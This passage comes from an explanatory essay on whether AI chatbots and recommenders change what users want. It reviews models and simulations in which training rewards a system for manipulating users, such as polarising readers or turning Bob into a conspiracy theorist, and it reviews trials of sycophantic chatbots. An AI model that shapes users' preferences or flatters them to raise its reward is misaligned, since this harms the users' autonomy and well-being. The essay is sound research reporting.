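- a set Θ of states of the person's mind
- a set *A* of actions the system can take
- a rule *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), which gives the probability that action *a* leads to a new state of the world *s*′ and a new state of mind θ′
- for each state of mind θ, a reward function *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which gives the value of a step as the person would judge it in that state of mind

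Because the new state of mind θ′ depends on the action, the system can influence the person who judges it.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob normally values a step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and at −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values a step at 100 if the system shows him another and at −100 if it leaves him alone. If the system stops showing him conspiracy theories, he returns to his normal preferences.

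Suppose training adds up the rewards for each step, using Bob's preferences at the time of that step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. So if training counts three or more steps, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist earns the most reward, even though ordinary Bob would want the system never to do it.

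The same numbers apply to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has more energy she wants the trainer to keep nudging her. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only these numbers can give both answers, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

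In this model, a state of mind includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so Bob may have acquired only new beliefs. Similarly, if training rewarded a chatbot for changing the man's state of mind, the chatbot might get as much reward for convincing him that he had treated his sister fairly as for changing what he wanted from her.

### Eight objectives

If a person's judgement can change, a developer has to decide which of their judgements to use in training. Carroll and colleagues compared eight options on several small examples. In one, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. In another, a reader clicks on clickbait and then loses faith in the site's recommendations.

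| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist if training counts three or more steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | It does so even if training counts only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
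| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | It pushes Derek into a life he hates |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how their mind develops | Often the system can only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step only | It serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | That of one state of mind, which the developer treats as correct | The developer may choose the wrong one |
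| ParetoUD | That of every state of mind the person could reach; each must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often the system can only do nothing |

All eight either permit influence that the researchers consider undesirable or are impractically cautious. ParetoUD, though cautious, doesn't forbid all influence. In another example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD allows the system to encourage either career.

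The examples are tiny, and the verdicts rest partly on the researchers' intuitions, which they acknowledge readers may not share. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that an objective isn't safe in every setting. We can't infer from these examples how common people like Bob are among real chatbot users.

### Why rating single replies gives no direct reward for later preferences

Ordinary training on approval resembles the myopic objective because it scores one reply at a time. If flattery in March makes the man more grateful for flattery in May, training credits his higher rating in May to the May reply, not to the March reply that changed him.

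Such training can still reward influence that takes effect before the rating. Carroll and colleagues point out that ordinary training looks more like the final-reward objective if each fragment of text, rather than each whole reply, counts as a step, because raters judge a reply after reading it. So a reply that soothes or persuades raters as they read may score higher. But the dispute is about lasting changes, and a change of mood or belief that lasts long enough to produce a thumbs up may be gone by the next morning.

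Counting more steps can encourage influence or discourage it. It allows training to reward slower kinds of influence, including those where later gains make up for early losses, as happened with Bob. It also takes later losses into account. Clickbait does well if training counts only one click, but badly if training also accounts for disillusioned readers clicking less afterwards, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. Similarly, a longer horizon would discourage flattery if users tire of it, but encourage it if they come to want more, as in the candour-and-praise example, where praise moved ahead only in the sixth round.

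Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind, the results of each action are certain, and a change from one state to the other is permanent. If the changed person would give a higher average reward per step than the unchanged person ever could, then over a long enough horizon the best strategy is to change them, because the added reward eventually exceeds any reward lost in making the change.

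### Training over a longer horizon

The most direct way to reward a system for changing its users is to train it on the total reward over many steps. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender trained this way, following up a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that such systems might learn to alter people's interests and beliefs.

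They call this user tampering, and say it is "learnable" if changing the user would raise the system's reward. A system "exploits" it only if it behaves differently than it would have after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' preferences.

The simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. There were five kinds of user; a strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Drawing on social media research, Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed partisan users to become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance, when they saw articles from the opposing side.

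With left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. These users became more left-wing, and it spent the second half showing them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to polarise the centrist user, so it showed that user what they already liked.

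The second quarter is the best evidence that the recommender was pursuing a change in the user. It gave up easy clicks, which made sense only because doing so changed the user. If flattery changed people only as a side effect of winning approval, a chatbot would have no reason to give up approval in a similar way.

A much simpler recommender earned a similar total by choosing at random for the first ten recommendations and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a safer one would have done about as well. The result also suggests that a developer who ruled out the polarising strategy might lose very little.

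The researchers chose a learning method that provably converges on the best strategy, so the simulation shows the best strategy in a world where they had made polarisation possible. A large model learning from noisy human reactions might never find that strategy.

Chatbot researchers are also starting to reward whole conversations instead of single replies, as the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes. In one of its examples, this kind of training raised a small model's accuracy on maths problems from 77.5% to 83.9%. Rewarding correct answers is unlikely to teach a chatbot to change what users want, but rewarding users' approval throughout a conversation might, because an early reply could then earn credit for making the user easier to please later.

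*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes learning directly from conversations, without separate ratings. It splits them into units, each containing the conversation so far, the chatbot's reply and the user's next message. That next message could show that the man felt reassured, but it comes too soon to show whether he will still want to confide in the chatbot in May.

### Engagement and retention targets

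A developer can also make users' later preferences affect training by rewarding the chatbot for continued use. If the man comes to prefer the chatbot to his friends, he will probably return more often, which would raise its score even if he rated each reply the same as before.

In Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* project, the main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict several reactions from real users, but used only the two that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs up. The team used these predictions to select training examples, then tested versions of the chatbot on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did better than the baseline, with gains of up to 8.8% in the breadth of engagement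 and 19.4% in its depth.

So the behavioural signals used in training covered ten minutes ahead at most, while the tests covered a week. A version's test results would have improved if it had made users want to talk to it more by the end of that week, or if it had been better at giving them what they already wanted. The published figures can't distinguish between these two effects.

Training directly on retention, meaning whether users come back, seems difficult. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot on hearts, warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that, in simulated dialogues, optimising a chatbot for predicted long-term retention alone raised that prediction by less than half as much as optimising it for a mixture of behavioural signals.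 When the reward was instead just the length of users' messages, the simulated users became more distressed and began to ruminate.

A chatbot may therefore learn little from a retention target alone, and most of what it learns may come from more immediate signals. None of these projects shows that a chatbot learned to keep users by changing their tastes.

### Retraining on users whom earlier versions have changed

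Repeated retraining can make a system act as if it were trained for long-term reward, even when it was not. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video without planning ahead, but it chose the one it predicted would lead to the most watching over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company repeatedly releases a system like this, records what users do and updates the predictions, the system will eventually behave as if it had been explicitly trained for long-term reward, provided its predictions are accurate enough. Each update reflects what usually follows a choice, including any change in the user, and the next version chooses accordingly. In practice, accurate predictions are hard to get and users change for other reasons, so a real system might never reach that point.

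This argument depends on a long-term measure such as session length. But even when a chatbot is trained only on immediate ratings, repeated retraining can amplify a change in users that it never directly rewarded. Suppose the first version happens to make people fonder of praise. The second version learns from these people's ratings, so it praises them more, which may make them even fonder of it. Over several versions, the flattery and users' taste for praise can both grow, although each version only responds to the tastes users already have. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used a fixed set of conversations in its experiments, but it recommends that chatbots keep learning from their users after release, which would make each round of retraining much shorter.

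Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that a reward for changing users can also come from how developers choose between systems. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change a system causes in its own future data, for instance by altering its users' interests or driving some users away. An incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the system learns as though the incentive didn't exist.

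In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly plays a game in which it can cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round. If training counts only the current round, the learner should defect, and learners that trained alone almost always did. The researchers then trained groups of these learners in parallel, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the learners often cooperated. Each learner's own training still counted only the current round, but those that had cooperated tended to be doing better when the researchers compared them.

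A company that keeps whichever chatbot does best in a week-long test is selecting in a similar way. But the effect in the game was stronger with larger groups and more frequent comparisons. Meta went through only 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, so this kind of selection would probably be weak.

Even without selection, one short-sighted learning method ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. It usually repeated its previous move, so most of its data came from cooperating after cooperating, which earned 0, or defecting after defecting, which earned −0.5. Cooperation therefore appeared to earn more, although defecting would have earned more in any single round. A chatbot that learns from its regular users could make the same error. If months of flattery have made them generous with their ratings, training may credit the latest flattering reply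 with approval that earlier ones produced.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Readers became more interested in whatever topic it put at the top of the page, and they visited more often if the top article suited them. When the researchers repeatedly selected the recommenders that best predicted clicks, accuracy improved, but readers' interests drifted further and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The change in the mix of readers is sorting, which can improve a recommender's score by removing people whose clicks are hard to predict, without altering anyone's tastes.

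The researchers tried to fix this by moving each learner between copies of its environment, so that another learner would benefit from whatever it had changed. For chatbots, this would mean rotating users among versions. Swapping environments removed most of the cooperation in the game but did not work well for the news recommender. The researchers had built drift into the news simulation, so readers' interests would have drifted even without selection.

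### Effects without incentives, and incentives without effects

A chatbot may change its users even if its training gives it no reason to. Krueger and colleagues note that removing an incentive to change people's preferences is different from adding an incentive to preserve them. In the 2022 simulation of recommenders, the myopic system still shifted users' preferences about half as far as the long-term one.

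The word "incentive" can obscure this because it has more than one definition. Carroll and colleagues say there is an incentive for influence whenever every optimal strategy changes how a person's state of mind develops, even if the change earns no reward. A narrower definition, which they attribute to Tom Everitt and colleagues, requires that the system could gain by controlling the person's state of mind. Suppose a chatbot flatters the man for an immediate thumbs up and makes him fonder of flattery by accident. He has changed just as much under either definition, but the chatbot has an incentive to influence him only under the broad one.

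Conversely, a company could reward retention for years without changing what anyone wants. Training might never produce a strategy that takes months to improve retention, or accurate answers might keep people coming back more reliably. A company's decision to reward retention should make us somewhat more suspicious that its chatbot changes users, but that suspicion still depends on whether flattery can change what people want. If it can't, a retention target can only reward the chatbot for serving users' existing tastes, or for keeping the people who enjoy flattery while others leave.

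## Why chat logs cannot decide, and which tests could

Growing demand for flattery can look the same in a chatbot's logs, the stored conversations and ratings, whether or not anyone's tastes have changed. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot has changed what users want will probably start with the logs anyway, because they cover millions of people and record what they did.

### One rise and three accounts of it

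Suppose a company follows 1,000 people who start using its chatbot in the same week. In week 1, 30% of those active give a thumbs up to a flattering reply, and in week 8, 45% do. At least three explanations fit these figures.

On the discovery account, 450 of the 1,000 people liked flattery before they arrived, and nobody's taste changes. At first the chatbot recognises and flatters only 300 of those 450. By week 8 it can recognise them all.

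On the acquired-taste account, only 300 people like flattery at the start. Each week, 3.4% of the rest come to like it. That makes about 24 converts in the first week and slightly fewer each week after, because fewer people remain to convert. After seven weeks, 450 people like flattery.

On the departure account, 300 people liked flattery all along, and 333 of the other 700 found it tiresome and left. The same 300 now make up 45% of the 667 who remain.

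As users discover flattering chatbots or leave them, the mix of people receiving flattery changes. This sorting can look like a change in what users want, even though each user wants the same things as before.

Logs that track individual users would help. A company that follows the same 1,000 people would notice if a third of them left, but could easily miss this if it looked only at total users while new ones kept arriving. It could also check how each person responded over time. If the discovery account is right, a user who likes flattery should approve the first time they get it, whereas a user who acquired the taste should pass over several flattering replies before starting to approve.

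In practice, this pattern is hard to see because people rate so few replies. A woman who leaves five flattering replies unrated and puts a heart on the sixth may have acquired a taste for flattery, or she may have enjoyed all six and rated only one. The chatbot may also have become better at flattering her. It may have started by praising her writing, which she didn't care about, and then praised her judgement, which would have pleased her from the start.

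### Lasting differences and the effects of past use

Economists faced the same problem when they studied unemployment. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, and *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) describes two possible explanations. Unemployment may change a person's preferences or opportunities, which Heckman calls true state dependence. Or people may differ in lasting ways that researchers haven't measured, so that past unemployment only identifies those who were always more likely to be out of work. He calls this spurious state dependence. The difference matters for policy because keeping people in work during a recession has lasting benefits only if unemployment itself makes later unemployment more likely.

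Lasting differences between users can make it look as if approving of flattery once makes someone much more likely to approve again. Suppose half of a chatbot's users approve of flattery in 80% of weeks and the other half in 20% of weeks, and these rates never change. Among people who approved last week, 68% will approve this week, compared with 32% of those who didn't. The gap arises because most of the people who approved last week belong to the first group, not because approving changed anyone's chance of approving again.

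Heckman explains the possibilities with urns. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn, and a red ball means the event happens. If people differ but past events have no effect, their urns contain different mixtures and they put every ball back. If there is true state dependence, people may start with identical urns, but they add more red balls each time they draw one. He also describes urns in which someone replaces some of the balls at random after each draw, whatever colour was drawn. Past draws then help to predict later ones for a while, although drawing a red ball has no effect on the urn. Similarly, the tastes of the man who quarrelled with his sister might drift for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

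A count of how often each person has experienced an event isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart. Heckman credits Bates and Neyman, who studied accidents, with showing in 1951 that researchers need histories of the same individuals over time. With such histories, they can fit an equation like this one:

*d*(*i*, *t*) = φ(*i*) + δ × (number of earlier periods in which *i* worked) + chance

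Here *d*(*i*, *t*) is 1 if person *i* works in period *t* and 0 otherwise. The personal constant φ(*i*) captures lasting differences between people, and δ measures the effect of past work. If researchers leave out the personal constants, they will overestimate δ, because people inclined to work will also have worked more in the past.

Heckman used a more flexible model to study married women's employment. Among women past their childbearing years, past work made present work more likely even after he allowed for lasting differences between the women. Methods that controlled poorly for those differences greatly overstated the effect. Among younger married women, the effect of past work was weak.

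A company could apply the same method to approval of flattery, but a positive δ would not prove that tastes had changed, because state dependence includes changes in people's circumstances as well as in their preferences. For example, the man's friends may stop ringing because he no longer rings them.

A personal constant also removes only the differences between users that stay the same over time. Heckman found that the unmeasured influences on women's employment changed over time, so assuming they were constant would have biased his results. And chatbots may give more flattery to users who have responded well to it before, in which case a user's exposure would depend on their taste from the beginning.

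### What ratings could reveal in theory

In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) asked whether ratings can reveal a user's original preferences when the recommendations are changing them. Their model, like the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, represents preferences and items as directions and scores each match from −1 to 1. The user's preferences move toward items they like and away from items they dislike.

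If the pull of each showing has a strength of 0.1 in the formula, a user who first rates an item 0.5 will rate it 0.83 after seeing it ten times. A recommender can therefore earn high ratings by finding something a user mildly likes and repeating it, without learning much about what else they like.

Dean and Morgenstern proved that researchers can still infer a user's original preferences from their ratings if the recommended items cover every dimension on which preferences vary. The proof guarantees only that similar starting preferences would produce different ratings, so it doesn't rule out very different ones producing the same ratings. It also assumes that researchers know exactly how each item changes the user, and that ratings contain no noise.

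Chat logs are unlikely to meet these conditions. If a chatbot flatters the man in every reply, the logs contain no evidence of how he would react to candour. More importantly, how flattery changes people is itself in dispute. If his approval rises over time, an analyst who assumes that tastes are fixed will attribute the rise to the chatbot getting to know him better, while one who assumes that exposure changes tastes can attribute it to a change in him.

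Carroll and colleagues use logs to learn the rule for how people change, but their method assumes a model of how people choose. Predicting people's choices well would not settle the question either. Lankireddy and colleagues point out that systems that track changing tastes make better recommendations, yet it remains unclear how those recommendations affect the tastes.

### Preferences that move with life events

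Even if a company could show that a user's tastes had changed, something in the user's life other than the chatbot might be responsible. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants described a new experience they expected to have in the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated them on a seven-point scale. They rated the same preferences again in the next survey.

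The main analysis covered 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings. After 17.5% of them, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Counting movements of two points or more raises the figure to 45.7%. So over two months, some of a chatbot user's preferences might well change a lot for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The man's quarrel with his sister is a life event too, and it happened just as he began to confide in the chatbot.

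The survey can't show how much of this movement the events caused. Participants chose preferences they thought might change, and people often give slightly different ratings when asked the same question twice. Li and colleagues left cancelled and postponed events out of their estimate, though these could have shown how far ratings move when the expected event doesn't happen. The participants were also unusual, since 87% worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40. But since events or inconsistent answers could explain the movement, a company would be unwise to compare users' preferences in weeks 1 and 8 and credit its chatbot with the difference.

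A company might try to find the causes by having a language model read the conversations. Li and colleagues used their survey to design simulated chat histories in which a life event changes a user's preferences. The user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference at the time. Models had to choose which of five replies best suited the user now. All 25 models in the main test did worse on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't, and the best model answered 52.8% of all the questions correctly.

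Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27% and 58% on a sample of questions about changed preferences, even when they received only the relevant conversations. With one added sentence that stated the change, they scored 49% and 69%. The researchers had deliberately kept difficult questions, so models would probably do better on ordinary conversations. Still, a model that reads logs for signs of changing tastes may miss changes that users never state.

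### An experiment that separates the accounts

Suppose the company instead randomly assigns 2,000 new users, half to a flattering chatbot and half to a neutral one. After seven weeks, it invites everyone back, including people who have stopped using their chatbot. Each person tries both kinds without knowing which is which and picks one to keep. Quarrels, new jobs and changes of mood should affect the two groups about equally, so a large difference in their choices would have to come from the chatbots.

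If the discovery account is right, 45% of each group will choose flattery, because 45% always liked it. If people acquire the taste, 45% of the flattering group will choose it but only 30% of the neutral group. If the departure account is right, 30% of each group will choose it once the company counts the people who left.

Counting the people who stopped using the chatbot is essential. If the company invites back only those who still use it, and nobody has left the neutral group, the departure account also predicts 45% against 30%. The company would then conclude that tastes had changed when nobody's had, even though it had assigned people to the groups at random.

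Real results might fall in between. If 45% of the flattering group and 38% of the neutral group chose flattery, the best estimate would be that 38% would have liked it anyway and that seven weeks of flattery added seven percentage points. Changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average. If 10% of users acquired the taste and another 10% grew tired of flattery, the two groups would look the same. To detect this, the company would need to know what each person chose before the experiment and check whether more people had switched in the flattering group.

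The company would usually need fewer than 200 people in each group to detect a 15-point difference, but more than 8,000 in each to detect a two-point difference reliably. A small trial that finds no difference may therefore be weak evidence against a modest effect, even though such an effect would matter across hundreds of millions of users.

A choice between two chatbots can show whether the man has acquired a taste for flattery, but not whether he has come to prefer a chatbot to his friends. To test that, researchers would have to add the option of talking to a person, and make it equally easy to start. They would also need a third group that used no chatbot, because even a neutral chatbot might change whom people want to confide in.

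### When the system learns too

Random assignment can still mislead if the system keeps adapting to its users. A short-video experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how this can happen. For about a week in 2022, the platform ran a campaign promoting clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed, and the clips led people to stay up watching. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from each group. The campaign boosted the clips' ranking only until a user had received one, and an average user received about 400 videos a day. Yet eight weeks after the campaign, treated users were still spending 3.6% more time on the platform between 1 and 5 a.m.

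An effect that outlasts its cause by two months looks like an acquired taste. To find out whether the users or the recommender had changed, the researchers divided viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users played

A change in the recommender would affect how many videos it recommended in each category. A new taste for celebrities would make users play a larger share of the celebrity and related videos they were offered.

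After the campaign, the recommender gave more space to categories such as games, anime and sports, which were popular with people who watched celebrity videos. Users also played a slightly larger share of the videos they received, but the increase covered almost every category and was not clearly greater in those related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category. They couldn't entirely rule out that the clips had made people fonder of the platform in general. But users hadn't watched more live streams, which the campaign's change to the recommender didn't cover, and this counts against that explanation.

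Random assignment showed that the campaign caused the extra viewing, but only the further analysis suggested that the recommender had changed and users' tastes had not.

A chatbot experiment could go wrong in the same way. After seven weeks, a flattering chatbot with a memory may have stored which compliments please the man, so he may choose it because it is tailored to him. The final choice should therefore be between fixed versions with no memory of him. The company should also not train the neutral chatbot on ratings from the flattering group during the trial. Otherwise the neutral group would start to receive flattery too, and the difference between the groups would shrink. Luo and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own experiment, because the platform's recommender learned from both groups.

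### Separating habit from temptation

An experiment could show that past use increases demand without showing whether people are glad to return or find it hard to resist. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) presents a model of social media use that separates these possibilities. It uses "habit formation" to mean any effect of past use on present demand, which is much broader than doing something without thinking about whether to do it.

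In the model, *x* is how much someone uses social media in a given period, and *s* is a stock of habit left by past use. The stock changes from one period to the next according to this rule:

*s*(*t* + 1) = ρ × (*s*(*t*) + *x*(*t*))

Because ρ lies between 0 and 1, past use builds up the stock but its influence fades. The value of using social media includes a term ζ*xs*. If ζ is positive, people gain more from using it now the more they have used it before.

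Temptation, which is separate from habit formation, makes people use a product more than they had planned. When they plan ahead, they value a period's use at *u*, but when the time comes, they act as if it were worth *u* + γ*x*. A product can exploit a temptation γ that people already have without changing it. Habit formation comes closer to shaping what users want, because the product changes later demand.

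In 2020, Allcott and colleagues tested the model on about 2,000 American adults, measuring their daily time on web browsers and five social media and video apps. To measure habit, they offered a random group $2.50 a day for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the next three weeks for 12 minutes less, about a fifth of the original reduction.

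To measure temptation, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits for each app. New limits took effect the next day, so people had to decide before they felt the urge to keep scrolling. The limits were optional, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

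Temptation and habit can reinforce each other, because giving in to temptation strengthens the habit, which increases later demand. When the researchers allowed for this, they estimated that people would use the apps for 48 minutes less a day, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including a straight-line relationship between price and demand. The participants had also volunteered through social media adverts at the start of the pandemic, so the results may not apply to everyone.

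*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, notes that habit formation doesn't necessarily make people worse off, since it can reflect learning or a useful investment. A woman who has learned how to get good recipes from a chatbot, for example, may use it more because it has become more useful to her. The experiment also measured only how much time people spent on social media, which doesn't show whether their tastes changed. People whose use stayed lower may have found other things to do in the evening while enjoying social media as much as before.

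A similar experiment could pay some users to avoid a flattering chatbot for three weeks and give others a setting that reduces flattery from the next day. If people still used the chatbot less after the payments ended, past use had been sustaining some of their demand. If many people chose in advance to reduce flattery, even though they enjoyed it when they got it, the chatbot would be exploiting a weakness they wanted to resist, and both explanations could apply to the same people.

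### Five tests compared

Changed beliefs could also explain the invented figures. Suppose 30% of users choose flattery at the start, and over seven weeks another 15% become convinced that the flattering chatbot is the better judge. This 15% still want a good judge as much as before. The table compares the predictions of this account and the other three.

| Test | Discovery | Acquired taste | Departure | Changed belief |
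|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: users choose between the two chatbots before using either | 45% choose flattery | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Common choice: both groups choose after seven weeks | 45% of the flattering group, 45% of the neutral group | 45% and 30% | 30% and 30%, counting people who left | 45% and 30% |
| Break: the flattering group stops for a month, then chooses | 45% | Between 30% and 45%, depending on how far the taste fades | 30%, counting people who left | 45%, unless people learn something during the break |
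| Correction: users see good evidence that the flattering chatbot misjudged them | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls towards 30% |
| Dose: random groups get 0, 4, 7 or 14 weeks of flattery | 45% in every group | 30%, 39%, 45% and 57% | 30% in every group, with more people leaving at higher doses | Rises with dose until no more people are persuadable |

The common choice is the best test for distinguishing sorting from changes in people, but it can't distinguish an acquired taste from a changed belief. Researchers need the correction for that. However, some people may have mistaken flattery for fairness long before they used this chatbot. If they stop choosing flattery after the correction, that shows their choice rested on a belief, but not that the chatbot gave them the belief. Researchers could check whether it did by correcting both groups and seeing whether the gap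 between them closes.

The baseline test works best with people who are new to chatbots, and few such people remain. Trying both chatbots also exposes people to some flattery, which might affect what they choose later. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the baseline test to a random half of the participants.

A break shows whether an acquired taste lasts. Heckman describes an urn in which an unbroken run of red balls keeps adding more red ones, but a single black ball removes everything the run has added. A taste like this would disappear at the first interruption, and researchers who tested people only after a break would wrongly conclude that it had never existed. They should therefore offer the common choice before the break and again after it. People may miss the chatbot most in the first few days of the break, so a choice made then might exaggerate how much they want it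 in the long run.

Researchers have to assign doses at random, because people who choose to use a chatbot heavily may have liked flattery more to begin with. They should also analyze everyone by assigned dose, including people who stop early, because those who finish 14 weeks will mostly be people who enjoy flattery. The predicted rise from 30% to 57% assumes a constant weekly conversion rate. If people also tire of praise, the share might rise for a month and then fall, and a trial that compared only 0 and 14 weeks could miss both changes.

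Few studies could run all five tests. But researchers could distinguish discovery, departure and a change in users by measuring preferences at the start and later giving everyone the same choice, including the people who left. Trials of repeated chatbot use have begun to include parts of this design.

### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI had already withdrawn the extremely flattering April version of GPT-4o, but many protesters missed the warmth of the version removed in August. Their protests don't show whether the chatbot had changed what they wanted or had given them something they already wanted.

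In one narrow sense, GPT-4o had changed what users wanted, since nobody could have been attached to that particular model before using it. But a new attachment can serve a desire that people already had. People who mourn the closure of a favourite café, for example, may have liked quiet cafés all their lives.

All the accounts predict that users would protest losing GPT-4o. Users who had always wanted warmth and affirmation would object to losing the best source they had found, and users who acquired the taste through months of use would object just as loudly. If people who disliked GPT-4o's manner had already moved to other chatbots, those who remained would include an unusually large share of its admirers. Some users may also have believed that GPT-4o gave better advice, or resented losing it without warning in the middle of a project.

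The protesters were not a random sample of users either. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, a tiny fraction can produce many complaints. Their messages are good evidence that some people strongly preferred GPT-4o that August and were distressed to lose it. But the messages don't show what those people wanted before they used GPT-4o, and there was no comparable group that had spent those months with a more neutral chatbot.

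OpenAI could have learned more by withdrawing GPT-4o from randomly chosen users at different times. A month after each withdrawal, it could have asked those users, and users who still had GPT-4o, to try it and its replacement without labels and choose one. If those who had lost GPT-4o chose it less often, continued use had probably been helping to sustain the preference. If they chose it just as often, the preference didn't depend on recent use, but it could have been either an old taste or a lasting new one. To tell these apart, OpenAI would have needed to measure what people wanted before they first used GPT-4o, or to have given a random group a different model from the start.

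## What randomised studies of repeated use have found

By late 2026, at least three research teams had run three- or four-week trials that randomly assigned what kind of chatbot people used or what they discussed with it. Afterwards, the teams asked participants where they would turn for advice or company. The answers are better evidence of whom people want to confide in than of their taste for flattery, because only one trial varied flattery, and it did not measure participants' demand for flattery before and after.

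### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports the trial that varied flattery, along with shorter experiments that help explain its results. One of these experiments compared the support people got from a sycophantic chatbot and a neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.73 standard deviations higher for validation, 0.54 higher for understanding and care, and 0.39 higher for giving people confidence about what to do next.

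In another experiment, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, talked to one of the two chatbots about their problem, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Compared with those who used the other chatbot, those who used the sycophantic one expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). Both differences were slightly larger among people who named a friend or relative than in the whole sample, which also included those who named a romantic partner.

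One conversation is unlikely to have changed what anyone wants from a friend. Expecting more effort is a prediction about another person, and feeling talked out is like having no appetite after a meal. Both could still reduce how often people confide in each other. If the man who quarrelled with his sister has already talked it through with a chatbot, he may not ring a friend afterwards, however much he values the friend.

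For the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample of American adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. Participants got a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week, each at least seven turns long. They chose from 16 topics, each about something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked such topics because flattery differs most from other replies when the user may be wrong. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, and none remembered earlier conversations.

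Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. People with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family.

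Each group was rating its own chatbot, so this result could look like the man's change of confidant even if what users want hasn't changed. If everyone wants to feel understood as much as they always have, people whose chatbot makes them feel understood will rate it closer to their friends than people whose chatbot is more reserved. The difference might have disappeared if the researchers had offered both groups the same sycophantic chatbot at the end.

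Participants' answers from before the trial don't solve this problem, because the first survey asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the one each person had been using. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore left the first answer out of their main analysis, although including it led to the same conclusion. The group without a chatbot doesn't solve it either, because it completed only the first and last surveys.

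The timing also fits the explanation that the sycophantic chatbot better satisfied desires users already had. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, whereas a taste acquired through repetition should emerge gradually. Feeling understood by the chatbot statistically accounted for 59% of the difference, but this figure is only suggestive because feeling understood was not randomly assigned.

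With repeated use, people did come to feel more understood by both the neutral and the sycophantic chatbot, and the increase was steeper for the sycophantic one. The chatbots had no memory, so they can't have come to know their users better. The users must have changed in some way, though perhaps they only got better at explaining themselves.

### Less satisfaction with other people

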